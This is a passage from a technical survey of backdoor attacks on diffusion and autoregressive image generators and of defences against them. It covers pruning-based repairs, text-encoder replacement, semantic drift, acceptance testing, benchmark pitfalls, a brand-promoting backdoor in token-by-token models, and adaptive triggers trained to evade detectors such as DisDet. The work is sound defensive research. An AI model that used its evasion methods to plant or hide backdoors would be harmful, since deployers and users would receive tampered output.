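| C | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 | Diff-Pruning |

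Diff-Pruning removes the channels with the lowest clean scores first. If a channel that carries the backdoor has a clean score of 0.10, Diff-Pruning reaches it only after removing every channel with a lower score. This may be why it had to cut far more of the network than Diff-Cleanse, which removed the backdoor by pruning 1% to 2% of the channels in each layer. Diff-Pruning needed 13% on DDPM and score-based models trained on CIFAR-10, 7% on DDPM models of faces, and 5% on latent diffusion models. When it removed only 2%, the backdoor still worked.

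### Restoring quality after pruning

Pruning damages ordinary pictures too, so Jiang and colleagues fine-tune the smaller network for 40 epochs. The model itself generates the training pictures, 6,000 for the smaller image sizes and 3,000 for 256-by-256 faces. The loss has two parts:

‖ε − ε_θ′(x_t, t)‖² + ‖ε_θ′(x_t, t) − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

The first part is ordinary diffusion training of the pruned network θ′. The second keeps its predictions close to those of the unpruned network θ. Although θ still has the backdoor, it is run only on clean inputs here, and its outputs on them carry little information about how it responds to the trigger. This helps keep fine-tuning from restoring the backdoor after pruning, and it is also why clean fine-tuning alone does not remove one. In a test on eight groups of models, FID rose by an average of 5.3 points with the first part alone and 3.4 points with both.

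Scoring and pruning take about a minute and fine-tuning takes about 40 minutes, compared with 18 to 51 hours to train the CIFAR-10 models from scratch on the same GPU.

| Attack | Model | Change in ASR, both methods | FID increase, Diff-Pruning | FID increase, Diff-Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | −100 points | 8.37 | 3.50 |
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, faces | −100 points | 8.03 | 3.14 |
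| VillanDiffusion | Fast samplers, CIFAR-10 | −96 points | 4.38 | 2.76 |
| VillanDiffusion | Fast samplers, faces | −93 points | 6.82 | 3.99 |
| VillanDiffusion | Score network, CIFAR-10 | −94 points | 7.89 | 3.62 |
| VillanDiffusion | Latent diffusion, faces | −96 points | 6.45 | 3.83 |
| TrojDiff | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | −100 points | 6.44 | 4.05 |
| TrojDiff | DDIM, CIFAR-10 | −91 points | 8.49 | 2.84 |
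| TrojDiff | DDPM, faces | −89 points | 5.51 | 3.16 |
| TrojDiff | DDIM, faces | −78 points | 7.02 | 3.95 |

Jiang and colleagues write that both methods remove the backdoor completely, and the two methods' ASR results match in every row. A smaller fall in ASR, such as 78 points, therefore most likely means that the trigger worked only 78% of the time before the repair. The average FID increase was 3.5 points for Diff-Cleanse and 6.9 for Diff-Pruning. An and colleagues report percentages for Elijah rather than points, so the two sets of figures don't show which repair harms image quality less.

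When Jiang and colleagues set trigger-sensitive channels to zero but left them in the network, the backdoor changed instead of disappearing, and the target appeared even in pictures made from clean noise. Backdoors also tended to return after fine-tuning, possibly because fine-tuning regrows zeroed weights that ordinary pictures also need. Removing the channels from the architecture prevents this regrowth.

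### Pruning with a poor trigger or none

Diff-Cleanse still worked when the recovered trigger was bad at activating the backdoor. Jiang and colleagues plotted the similarity of the images generated with the recovered trigger against the real trigger's attack success rate (ASR) after pruning, and the ASR was close to zero even when the recovered trigger was weak. They had expected this because they hypothesized that channels that respond to the recovered trigger also respond to the attacker's. Elijah's repair, by contrast, probably needs a trigger that works. Testing Diff-Cleanse with a random pattern in place of the recovered trigger would show how much it depends on its trigger search.

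Diff-Pruning's results are more useful to a defender who has no trigger at all. They suggest that a cut of 5% to 13%, followed by fine-tuning, can remove a noise backdoor without knowledge of the trigger, while raising FID by about seven points. However, Jiang and colleagues chose the smallest cut that removed the backdoor in each case, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which cut that is. The safest choice would be the largest cut, 13%, even on models that needed only 5%, so quality would probably fall more than the table suggests.

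These experiments used models that generate small images from noise alone. Jiang and colleagues left out prompt triggers, which they think defenders can counter by checking the text encoder or the distribution of generated images. However, checking the encoder misses backdoors in the denoising network.

### Replacing the text encoder

A backdoor in the text encoder may be much simpler to remove. Developers usually take the encoder unchanged from an outside source, as Struppek and colleagues point out, so the original is often still available from the organisation that released it. Stable Diffusion's denoising network, for example, was trained with a published CLIP encoder that stayed fixed. If an attacker has altered only the encoder, putting the published version back restores the original vectors for every prompt, and the defender doesn't need to know the trigger, the target or even whether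 there was a backdoor.

Wang and colleagues divide the attacks on text-to-image models by component, and this largely determines when replacement helps.

| Attack | What it alters | After replacing the text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling the Artist | Text encoder | Backdoor gone |
| Personalisation with Textual Inversion | An entry in the encoder's dictionary | Backdoor gone, along with the new entry |
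| Personalisation with DreamBooth | Denoising network | Backdoor remains |
| VillanDiffusion, caption version | Denoising network | Backdoor remains |
| BadT2I | Denoising network | Backdoor remains |
| EvilEdit | Cross-attention weights in the denoising network | Backdoor remains |

A defender can first compare the encoder's weights with the published ones. Comparing the values is better than comparing file checksums, because saving the same weights in a different format changes the checksum. If every weight matches, any backdoor must be outside the encoder.

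This check takes longer on newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3, which has three text encoders, because the defender has to compare each one. *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) notes that research on text triggers has mostly covered models with a single small encoder, and that models with several large ones have been little studied.

### When the encoder has legitimate changes

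Replacing the text encoder with a stock copy doesn't work if the developer changed the encoder for a good reason. Struppek and colleagues note that their attack technique can make an encoder forget phrases connected with nudity or violence. *Buster* (2024) similarly implants a semantic backdoor in the text encoder to reduce pornographic and other unsafe pictures. A stock copy would remove this protection, along with any dictionary entries a company had added for its own products. If the developer trained the encoder and the denoising network together, the network would also receive vectors it is no longer adapted to. *Backdoor Sentinel* raises the same objection to replacing a whole model, since a service provider would lose the capabilities that set its service apart.

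A company that made the changes itself can repeat them on a clean copy of the encoder if it kept the data. If somebody else made them, the defender can use the published encoder as a reference and look for tokens whose vectors have moved unusually far. TokenScanner does much the same for LoRA files that change the text encoder. Scoring all 49,408 CLIP tokens in four short templates means encoding about 200,000 texts, which probably takes minutes on a GPU. The flagged tokens will include legitimate changes too, so the defender has to compare them with what the developer says they changed. This search may miss triggers made of several tokens or a whole sentence.

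The defender could also train the suspect encoder f towards the published one on many prompts x by minimising

Σ_x ‖f(x) − f_clean(x)‖²

and leave out prompts about the concepts that the developer changed on purpose. Ordinary captions alone would have the same weakness as clean fine-tuning, because they exert little pressure on a trigger they don't contain. But the published encoder gives a correct answer for any text, so the training prompts can include every token in the vocabulary, look-alike letters and invisible characters. This could remove one-token triggers without identifying them. It might also weaken the legitimate changes that the defender wants to keep, since the same weights produce all the vectors.

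### How encoder attacks change ordinary prompts

*PEPPER* notes that a backdoor's effect can spread from the trigger to neighbouring tokens in text embedding space. Its defence rewrites each prompt into one that is distant in meaning but should produce a similar image, and adds inconspicuous details. This moves the prompt out of the affected region without access to the weights, but leaves the encoder unchanged.

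In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) studied what happens to prompts in that area without the trigger. They planted Rickrolling's attribute backdoor in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, so that a trigger made the picture black and white. The model then often failed to draw black-and-white pictures when asked for them without the trigger. For example, the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat" produced a colour picture.

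Chen and Zhu call this semantic drift and measure it in two ways. The first compares the clean and the backdoored encoder's vectors for the same prompt:

SDS(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_bd(x))

The semantic drift score (SDS) is zero if the backdoor hasn't changed the direction of the prompt's vector. The second measure generates a picture with each encoder from the same starting noise and asks a separate, clean CLIP model how well each picture matches the prompt:

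Δs = s(x, I_bd) − s(x, I_clean)

Here s is the CLIP similarity between prompt and picture, so a negative Δs means the backdoored model follows the prompt less well. Each style target had 120 prompts that combined 20 subjects, such as a woman or a bridge, with six descriptions of the style, such as "grayscale photo". Another 120 prompts paired the same subjects with neutral words such as "photo".

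| Backdoor's target | Mean drift of related prompts, relative to neutral ones | Difference in Δs between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white style | 9.43 times | t = −3.61, p < 0.001 |
| Blurred style | 3.17 times | Not reported |
| Dog | 1.50 times | t = 0.21, p = 0.83 |

For the black-and-white backdoor, Chen and Zhu report that Δs reached −0.10, about a third of the usual similarity of 0.30, while it stayed near zero for the neutral prompts. The −0.10 figure seems to describe the worst-affected prompts. With 120 prompts in each group, a t of −3.61 means the group averages differ by a little under half a standard deviation, so the typical prompt lost much less similarity.

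The evidence for object targets is weak. Chen and Zhu argue that the dog backdoor still caused failures among the worst-affected prompts. At the 5th percentile, Δs was −0.0261 for prompts about dogs and −0.0229 for the others, but at the 1st percentile the other prompts did slightly worse. With groups of this size, these small differences could be due to chance.

Struppek and colleagues had reported only a small drop in CLIP similarity for their attack, from about 0.30 to 0.28. Chen and Zhu attribute the difference to averaging. If 1% of the test captions describe a black-and-white picture and the similarity for each falls by 0.10, the average over all captions falls by only 0.001.

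They trace the drift to two competing goals in the attacker's training. The encoder must give triggered prompts the vector of the target description, but it must also leave the vectors of clean prompts alone. The target's own vector hardly moves, while nearby descriptions shift to make room. For a prompt a small distance δ from the target x₀, the shift Δf (the backdoored vector minus the clean one) is approximately

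Δf(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δf(x₀) + J·δ

where J is the Jacobian of Δf at x₀. To estimate the effect of J, Chen and Zhu reword a prompt slightly and divide the change in Δf by the change in the clean vector. If rewording moves the clean vector by 2 and changes Δf by 0.5, the ratio is 0.25. The ratios were higher around the black-and-white style than around neutral prompts, and the shifts there were concentrated in fewer directions.

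The type of attack also matters. Textual Inversion changes one dictionary entry and leaves the encoder's weights frozen, and Chen and Zhu found almost no loss on trigger-free prompts, apart from a few outliers. In principle, a prompt without the altered entry should give exactly the same vectors as before, so the outliers may be measurement noise. Chen and Zhu leave attacks on the denoising network to future work.

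### Repairs that only disable the trigger

T2IShield's repair gives the trigger the meaning of an empty prompt. Chen and Zhu argue that the repaired encoder returns nearly the same vector as the backdoored one for a prompt without the trigger, so the ASR can fall to zero while the drift remains. They give reasoning for this but no measurements of repaired encoders. But their argument fits the formula for ReFACT's edit, which changes other words only to the extent that their keys align with the trigger's. Distilling the denoising network would also leave the drift, because it doesn't change the encoder.

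The usual tests of a repair could miss this drift. Wang and colleagues compared each repaired picture with the one the same prompt gives without the trigger. If the comparison picture was made with the backdoored encoder, it had the drift too, and a high similarity would show only that the repair had restored the drifted behaviour.

Replacing the encoder removes both the trigger and the drift, since every prompt then has an SDS of zero. If the encoder can't be replaced, Chen and Zhu suggest aligning it with a clean reference on a wide range of prompts while keeping prompts with similar meanings close together. This is the alignment loss above with an extra constraint, and it still needs to be tested experimentally.

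Drift might also help a defender find the target. A defender with a clean encoder to compare against could compute the SDS for prompts about hundreds of styles and objects without generating any images. A cluster of high scores around "grayscale" and "monochrome" would suggest that the attacker had targeted that style. This should work better for styles than for objects, given the weak result for dogs. A deliberate safety edit could produce a similar cluster around the concepts it suppresses, so the defender would need the developer to explain what changed.

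## Checking a repair and comparing defences on a common benchmark

A repaired model can have an ASR of zero and still produce poor images for some prompts, respond to a near-copy of the trigger, or retain a backdoor that later training reactivates. Before deploying the model, the operator should therefore compare it with a saved copy from before the repair. The comparison should use the same prompts, starting noise, sampler and guidance scale for both models, so that any difference between the images comes from the repair.

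### An acceptance procedure

1. Generate pictures with the known trigger on both models and measure the ASR. The old model must still produce the target. If it doesn't, the test setup is wrong and a zero from the repaired model means nothing.
2. Search the repaired model for a trigger again.
3. Compare the FID of the two models on inputs without the trigger.
4. Compare how well their pictures match the prompts.
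5. Try inputs that resemble the trigger, and look at the pictures.
6. Fine-tune a copy of the repaired model briefly on ordinary data, then repeat the first check.

Step 2 calls for a new search because An and colleagues found that, after a shortened version of Elijah's repair, the attacker's trigger stopped working but a different pattern still produced the target. However, running Elijah's search on a model that Elijah repaired is a weak check, because the repair trains the network to ignore a shift at the first denoising step, which is where the search looks for one. A search that covers several denoising steps, such as PureDiffusion's, is more likely to find any remaining trigger, and the operator should start it from several random patterns.

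No comparable search exists for prompt triggers, but the operator can run a white-box detector such as NaviT2I on prompts that contain the old trigger. If the pictures look normal but the score is still far above the scores of clean prompts, the network may still be reacting to the trigger. A repair that gives the trigger a new meaning can also produce an unusual score, so a high score is a reason to investigate further but not enough to reject the model.

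The inputs to try in step 5 depend on the trigger.

| Trigger | Variants to try |
|---|---|
| Pattern in the starting noise | The pattern at half strength and at one and a half times its strength, moved by a few pixels, or with part of it missing |
| Invisible or look-alike character | Several copies, other positions in the prompt, other characters that look the same |
| Word or phrase | Each word alone, the words in another order, synonyms, misspellings, translations |
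| Sentence structure or meaning | Paraphrases and new sentences with the same structure |

The operator should also try prompts that openly ask for the target, because its ordinary meaning can be damaged by the repair or by semantic drift from the backdoor itself. If the repair edited the text encoder, the operator can run the denoising network with the published encoder. If the trigger works again, the repair left the backdoor in the denoising network.

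Step 6 is based on Jiang and colleagues' pruning experiments. When they set channels to zero without removing them, backdoors tended to return during fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes the model for its own products every month could undo such a repair without noticing.

### How low the ASR has to be

An ASR of 1% after a repair can still be too high, because a customer who knows the trigger can try it many times. If each try works with probability a, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − a)^k. At an ASR of 1% and 100 tries, this is 63%. The operator can also solve the formula for the ASR that keeps this chance below 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the ASR is below a takes about 3/a triggered pictures, if none of them shows the target.

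| Tries the customer can make | Highest acceptable ASR | Triggered pictures needed, none showing the target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51% | 590 |
| 100 | 0.051% | 5,850 |
| 1,000 | 0.0051% | 58,500 |

At the 14 seconds per picture that Wang and colleagues measured, the middle row takes about 23 hours on one GPU. The repair papers used far fewer pictures, often 100 for each trigger. Whether that is enough depends on the target, since a firm might tolerate an occasional black-and-white picture but probably not an occasional illegal one.

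### The cutoff behind an ASR

For a fixed-image target, researchers often count an attack as successful when the MSE between the generated picture and the target falls below a cutoff, and the choice of cutoff can determine whether a repair appears to work. Suppose five pictures generated with the trigger by a repaired model have MSEs of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03, 0.08 and 0.21. The ASR is 20% with a cutoff of 0.01, 60% with 0.05 and 80% with 0.1. The pictures at 0.02 and 0.03 may be faint but recognisable copies of the target, yet the 0.01 cutoff would count them as failed attacks. Plotting all the MSEs next to those for pictures made without the trigger avoids having to choose a cutoff.

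For other targets the judge is usually a model, and it makes mistakes. If it recognises the target in a share p of the pictures that show it, and wrongly reports it in a share f of those that don't, then

true ASR = (measured ASR − f) / (p − f)

If p is 90%, f is 5% and the measured ASR is 8%, the true ASR is about 3.5%. The operator can estimate f by running the judge on pictures from prompts without the trigger, and p by checking some of the old model's triggered pictures by hand. A repaired model that scores 5% with this judge may have no backdoor left. A score of 0% would be slightly suspicious, because the judge should wrongly flag a few normal pictures.

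### FID and the number of images

The operator must estimate the mean and covariance in the FID formula from a limited number of pictures, and the estimation error raises FID on average, even for a perfect generator.

Take a simplified case in which each picture has d independent features with variance 1, the generator matches the real pictures exactly, and the statistics of the real pictures are known. The true FID is 0. With N generated pictures, the squared error in the estimated mean averages d/N. The error in the estimated covariance adds roughly d²/(4N) when N is much larger than d. For d = 100, this gives:

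| Generated pictures | From the mean | From the covariance | FID of a perfect generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 3,000 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If the operator had measured FID on 10,000 pictures from the old model and 1,000 from the repaired one, the repair would seem to raise FID by about 2.3 points even if image quality had not changed. That is the same order as the average increase of 3.5 points that Jiang and colleagues report for Diff-Cleanse. The network usually used for FID gives 2,048 features with very unequal variances, so the real error would differ in size but would still make the repaired model look worse.

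Using the same number of pictures for both models removes most of the error that sample size causes in FID. Some can remain because the error also depends on how varied each model's pictures are, which a repair can change. Repeating the measurement with different starting noise shows how much FID varies by chance.

The CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, can detect smaller changes if the operator runs the original and repaired models on the same prompts with the same starting noise. Suppose the average score over 500 prompts falls by 0.005 after the repair. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the two models use different prompts, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.011 to a rise of 0.001, so the fall could be chance. With the same prompts and noise, the differences between paired scores might have a standard deviation of only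 0.03. The interval then runs from a fall of 0.008 to a fall of 0.002, which is a small but real loss. The operator should calculate the change separately for ordinary prompts, prompts that share words with the trigger, and prompts about the target, because damage in a small group may barely change the overall average.

### When a score falls because the pictures are broken

An ASR of zero does not by itself show that a repair worked, because a model that returns grey noise for every prompt also scores zero. In BackdoorDM, Lin and colleagues therefore pair ASR with two other scores. The preservation success rate (PSR) measures whether a triggered picture still matches the prompt apart from what the attacker changed. The accuracy on clean prompts (ACC) measures whether the model draws ordinary requests correctly. Together, the three scores can distinguish a repaired model from a broken one.

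| ASR | PSR | ACC | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | High | High | The repair worked |
| Near zero | Low | High | The trigger no longer produces the target but still spoils the picture |
| Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | The model is broken, or something has blocked every prompt |
| High | High | High | The backdoor still works, and it changes only part of the picture |

UCE's edits to Rickrolling's triggers probably belong in the second row, since they ended the attack but left the pictures hardly closer to normal.

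### What BackdoorDM contains

The same problems affect comparisons between defences, and a benchmark can reduce them by running every method in the same code with the same measures. Lin and colleagues published one such benchmark, BackdoorDM, at NeurIPS in 2025. Its published abstract lists nine attacks, four defences, three visualisation tools, three types of attack and five types of target. The attacks include BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion, which use noise triggers, and Rickrolling the Artist, BadT2I, EvilEdit and personalisation, which use prompt triggers. The defences are Elijah, TERD, T2IShield and the prompt alteration of Chew and colleagues.

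Lin and colleagues use GPT-4o, identified in the published abstract only as a multimodal large language model, to judge the pictures. It answers questions about each picture, so the same procedure can handle a patch, a swapped object and a change of style, each of which would otherwise need its own classifier. However, the provider can change or withdraw GPT-4o, and later researchers could then not reproduce the scores exactly. The choice of judge also affects the scores a great deal, as the 24-point gap between GPT-4o and an image classifier on EvilEdit showed. Lin and colleagues compute FID on 10,000 images, which avoids the worst of the sample-size problem within the benchmark.

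The benchmark's four defences don't form a single ranking, because two deal with noise triggers and two with prompts. They don't include any of the newer repairs or any of the detectors that followed T2IShield, such as NaviT2I and DAA.

### T2IShield and prompt alteration in the benchmark

In the first version of their paper, Lin and colleagues report that T2IShield reduced ASR, PSR and ACC by their full starting values, leaving all three at zero. The ASR alone would suggest complete success, in line with the 99% that Wang and colleagues reported. But an ACC of zero means that the model, or the system around it, no longer answered any ordinary prompt correctly. Wang and colleagues found almost the opposite for their best repair, after which triggered pictures were 0.80 to 0.90 similar to the normal ones.

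The paper does not explain the zeros. The edit may have ruined the model in this implementation, or there may be an error in the scoring. The evaluation may instead have counted a blocked prompt as a failure on every measure, but then T2IShield would have had to block all the clean prompts, far more than the 3% to 49% that its developers' figures imply. Under any of these explanations, the benchmark gives no evidence that T2IShield removes a backdoor and leaves a usable model, and little evidence that it cannot do so when set up as its developers intended.

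Lin and colleagues tested prompt alteration only in its synonym mode. Replacing words with synonyms can break triggers such as "latte coffee" or "beautiful dog", but a zero-width space and "mignneko" have no synonyms, and the Cyrillic "o" in Rickrolling needs the defence's look-alike dictionary. The benchmark's scores therefore cover only one part of the defence, and a poor score against a character trigger would be weak evidence about the full method.

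A common benchmark fixes the models and the measures, but someone still has to choose each defence's settings, and has little reason to choose them as carefully as its developers did. This can make a defence look worse than it is, while papers that propose a defence are biased in its favour. TERD's developers found that Elijah did badly, and Truong and Le found weaknesses in both. These findings may be right, but each group chose the tests in which its own method did well.

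### Why scores from separate papers are hard to compare

Some detectors, such as T2IShield and DAA, learn from the same attack they are tested on, which can greatly raise their accuracy. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 95% and its scores follow normal distributions with equal spread. With the best possible cutoff for that attack, its accuracy is 88%. If the cutoff is instead set elsewhere, at three standard deviations above the clean average, the detector catches 25% of the triggers and its accuracy is 62%. AUROC is fairer for comparing signals, but an operator has to choose a cutoff without seeing the attack and will get an accuracy closer to 62%.

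Even attacks with the same name differ between papers. EvilEdit's ASR before any defence was 46.8% in *Backdoor Sentinel*, which matches neither of BackdoorDM's two figures. When an attack is weak, a detector's score also depends on how the test counts prompts whose trigger fails. Suppose a trigger works 40% of the time, and an image-only detector flags 90% of the pictures that show the target and 10% of the others. The detector catches 42% of positive cases if the test counts every prompt with the trigger as positive, but 90% if it counts only those where the target appears, as *BlackMirror* does.

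FID depends on which reference images are used and how many. The developers of BadT2I measured FIDs of about 13 for their backdoored versions of Stable Diffusion. *Backdoor Sentinel* starts from BadT2I models with FIDs of 39 and 41, because it compares them with images from a clean generator and probably uses fewer images. The higher FIDs don't mean that these models were three times worse. Changes in FID are easier to compare than levels, but a four-point change from 13 doesn't mean the same thing as a four-point change from 40.

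Detectors for whole models have a similar difficulty, because their verdicts depend on the reference models, as Elijah's uneven results suggested.

### Which generators researchers have tested

Most of the evidence comes from small or old models. The table lists the architectures on which researchers have tried the defences described so far.

| Generator | Defences tested on it |
|---|---|
| Models that draw small images or faces from noise alone | Elijah, TERD, PureDiffusion, DIFFDEFEND, Diff-Cleanse, UFID, DisDet |
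| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | Nearly all defences for prompt triggers |
| Stable Diffusion XL | *Backdoor Sentinel*'s repair, NDDL's search for trigger words |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, with a transformer as its denoising network | NaviT2I, NDDL |
| PixArt-α, also with a transformer | NDDL |

Lin and colleagues also ran tests on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and with different samplers, but their benchmark centres on Stable Diffusion 1.x and models that don't take prompts.

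Defences for noise triggers are furthest from current practice. In a large text-to-image model, the prompt changes the network's output at every step, so a search for the trigger would have to find a noise pattern that works across prompts, or use one prompt and assume the backdoor doesn't depend on it.

Evidence on detecting prompt triggers in diffusion transformers is limited but fairly encouraging. Zhai and colleagues got good results with NaviT2I on Stable Diffusion 3.5, although subtle targets remained difficult. Repair has hardly been tried on these models. ReFACT edits a single matrix in one text encoder, so in a model with three encoders, the other two could still carry the trigger's meaning.

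### Generators without a denoising network

Some newer models produce pictures in a quite different way. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Token by Token, Compromised*, study unified autoregressive models, which generate text and images with one transformer. The model represents a picture as a sequence of discrete tokens x_1 to x_n, much like words, and draws them one at a time:

p(x) = Π_i p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

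A model that generates images and text token by token uses every token it has produced as input for the next one. It has no Gaussian starting array to hide a trigger in and no denoising steps, but Braun and colleagues show that a backdoor can use the earlier tokens instead. In their attack, ToBAC, a word such as "cool" in the request leads the model to draw a picture containing a logo or symbol, and the tokens of that picture then lead it to write text promoting the same thing. A user who asks for "a bus shelter with a cool poster" might get a brand's logo on the poster and praise for the brand underneath.

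Braun and colleagues got matching promotion in picture and text in 55% of generations from the model LIQUID when they had access to its weights. Without access to the weights, they poisoned the training data and reached an average success rate of 63.1% on Janus-Pro. Poisoning 1% of the training samples was enough to link the word to the picture and the picture to the text.

They describe existing defences, including trigger inversion, attention-based detection and concept erasure, as methods for diffusion models. They know of no earlier work showing backdoors in autoregressive image generation, so defenders had no published attack of this kind to test against. Each method's requirements give some idea of which ones could carry over to autoregressive models.

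| Defence | What it needs | Use on a unified autoregressive model |
|---|---|---|
| Elijah, TERD, PureDiffusion | Gaussian starting noise | None |
| *Backdoor Sentinel*'s detector | Predicted noise at successive steps | None in its present form |
| T2IShield, DAA, SET | Cross-attention from image regions to prompt tokens | Would need a new version for attention within one sequence |
| NaviT2I | Network activity at the first denoising step | Might work on activity at the first image tokens |
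| UFID | Finished pictures | Runs, but a logo leaves most of the picture free to vary |
| BlackMirror | The prompt and finished pictures | Runs, and could report the logo as an object nobody requested |
| Prompt alteration | The prompt | Runs, but protects only against triggers in the text |

These judgements are based on how the methods work and still need to be tested in experiments. BlackMirror looks the most promising for ToBAC's logos, provided that its vision-language model includes a small symbol on a poster in at least three of its five lists.

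Braun and colleagues propose their own defence, which acts during training. The attacker's data contains pairs that lead from a triggered request to a poisoned picture, and pairs that lead from a poisoned picture to a promotional text. The defence trains the model on overlapping pairs in both directions, so that it also learns to go from the picture back to the text that described it. Presumably this weakens the link between the picture and the promotional text, because the model also learns to follow the picture with an ordinary description. They report that the defence substantially reduces the attack's success and preserves the model's general performance.

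This defence helps a company that trains its own model on data it doesn't trust. Someone who downloads a finished model can't be sure that its developer trained it this way, and an attacker who controls the training can leave the defence out. Text screening also covers only part of the risk, because ToBAC's second link starts from a picture. A customer who uploads a photograph that happens to contain the logo could set off the promotional text with a prompt that contains no trigger.

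## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Researchers have tested most detectors and repairs on attacks that were not designed to evade them. But an attacker can read the defence papers, run the published code on the backdoored model and keep changing the attack until the defence fails. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called adaptive. A defence that has never been tested against one may score well because the attackers were not trying to evade it.

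A clean model also passes a detector, so a fair test must check, on the same model, whether the detector misses the backdoor, whether the trigger still produces the target, and whether ordinary inputs still give good pictures. If a share p of triggered inputs gets past the detector and a share a of those yields the target, the attacker succeeds with probability p·a, which is zero if either share is zero. If ordinary pictures get visibly worse, users will reject the model before anyone uses the trigger.

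### Suppressing the shift that Elijah looks for

An and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on Elijah. In one, the attacker adds Elijah's repair loss to the backdoor training, so that the network learns to treat triggered noise like clean noise at the first denoising step. In the other, the attacker trains the first step on clean inputs only and plants the distribution shift in the later steps, because Elijah's search examines only the first. Neither attack succeeded in implanting the backdoor. An and colleagues describe these results only in words and don't report an ASR, an FID or the number of attempts.

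They attribute the first failure to the repair loss suppressing the shift that the backdoor relies on. This explanation is convincing for attacks that use an ordinary sampler. However, TrojDiff's network already predicts plain noise when the trigger is present, and the attacker's own sampler removes the trigger. An attacker who controls the sampling code may therefore be able to satisfy much of the repair loss and keep the backdoor.

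They explain the second failure by saying that a clean first step can't supply the shift that the next step needs. But on BadDiffusion's 1,000-step schedule, a first step that ignores the trigger passes on 1.01 times the trigger instead of 1.00 times, and a 1% error seems too small to stop an attack. The attack may instead have failed because it is hard to teach one network opposite responses at neighbouring steps. Defenders shouldn't count on that difficulty, and a search that covers several steps, such as PureDiffusion's, doesn't depend on it.

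### Making the trigger fainter

TERD detects a backdoor by measuring how far the recovered trigger moves the noise distribution, so the obvious way to evade it is to use a weaker trigger. Mo and colleagues tested this by multiplying each attack's trigger by a factor η between 0 and 1. TERD still detected the backdoors reliably until η became very small. At 0.1 for TrojDiff, for example, it missed some of the backdoored models. At such small values, the models also generated much worse ordinary images, which Mo and colleagues argue a person would notice.

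TERD's formula suggests why η has to be so small. When the noise keeps its usual spread, the mean divergence M is the trigger's squared length divided by twice the number of input values, so M shrinks with η². The table assumes a trigger of length 20 on a CIFAR-10 model with 3,072 input values.

| Scale η | Length of the trigger | TERD's mean divergence M | Triggered arrays that look more like clean noise |
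|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.065 | Almost none |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.016 | 3 in 10 million |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.0026 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0007 | 16% |

The clean model in the earlier worked example had an M of 0.005. The trigger's M falls below that level somewhere between η = 0.5 and η = 0.2, which is also where triggered and clean noise begin to overlap. The training data pairs arrays in the overlap with both the target and ordinary pictures, so the network learns a compromise between them and its ordinary pictures get worse.

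This account fits BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion better than TrojDiff. TrojDiff's blending factor of 0.6 makes the triggered noise narrower than ordinary noise however faint the trigger is, so the two shouldn't overlap unless the experiment also scaled the blending factor. Detection may have fallen at 0.1 because the search failed to recover the blending factor.

Mo and colleagues also varied the trigger's size from 4 by 4 to 14 by 14 pixels, and TERD still detected every model. They didn't go below a poisoning rate of 2% because the attack stops working there. Each test changed one setting of an existing attack, and none had the attacker train the trigger or the model against TERD's own loss.

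### A trigger trained to pass

Sui and colleagues found that DisDet, their histogram check on the starting noise, caught every fixed trigger. They then optimised a trigger to bring its histogram score below the detector's cutoff and trained a backdoor with it.

| Data and target | Score of clean noise | Score of the new trigger | Cutoff | Triggered arrays that pass | ASR with the detector running | Change in FID from the clean model |
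|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, class | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.067 | 99.9% | 80–82% | −0.16 to +0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, single picture | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.067 | 99.9% | 99.9% | −0.21 to +0.13 |
| Faces, class | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.016 | 99.8% | 85–86% | −0.35 to −0.05 |
| Faces, single picture | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.016 | 99.8% | 99.8% | −0.44 to −0.08 |

The ranges cover the DDPM and DDIM samplers. The attack meets all three conditions. Triggered noise passes as often as clean noise, the target appears in at least 80% of images, and FID worsens by at most 0.13. On CIFAR-10, triggered noise scores slightly lower than real Gaussian noise.

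Because a histogram ignores position, the trigger can be large as long as its values, mixed with the noise, follow the usual bell curve. With a blending factor of 0.6, the noise contributes a variance of 0.36, so the trigger has to supply about 0.64 for the total to reach 1. Over 3,072 values, the trigger's length is then √(0.64 × 3,072), or about 44, which is longer than many triggers that were not designed to be hidden. Sui and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this, since the average absolute size of the trigger's values grew during training as the histogram score fell.

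A trigger this long should be easy to detect by other means. If TERD or PureDiffusion recovered it even roughly, the likelihood test would almost never miss it. A service could also compare noise arrays from different requests. Two clean CIFAR-10 arrays have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, while two arrays that share this trigger would have a similarity of about 0.64. The service would have to ignore exact repeats, because customers who reuse a seed would send identical arrays. These are calculations, and no one has published results for either test on this trigger.

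### Whether defenders can test themselves

Of the three groups, only Sui and colleagues optimised the trigger directly against the detector's score, and only their attack succeeded outright. They were also the only group with a reason to want the attack to work, since their paper presents the evading trigger as a contribution. The other two groups, An and colleagues and Mo and colleagues, each briefly tried to break a defence they had proposed themselves.

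If a defence's developers try to break it and fail, that is weak evidence that it is robust, because they may not have tried hard enough or had the skill. Mo and colleagues, and then Jiang and colleagues, ran Elijah on ordinary attacks and got much worse results than its developers had reported, and an ordinary test is far easier to get right than an adaptive one. If the developers do break their own defence, as DisDet's did, that is strong evidence of a weakness.

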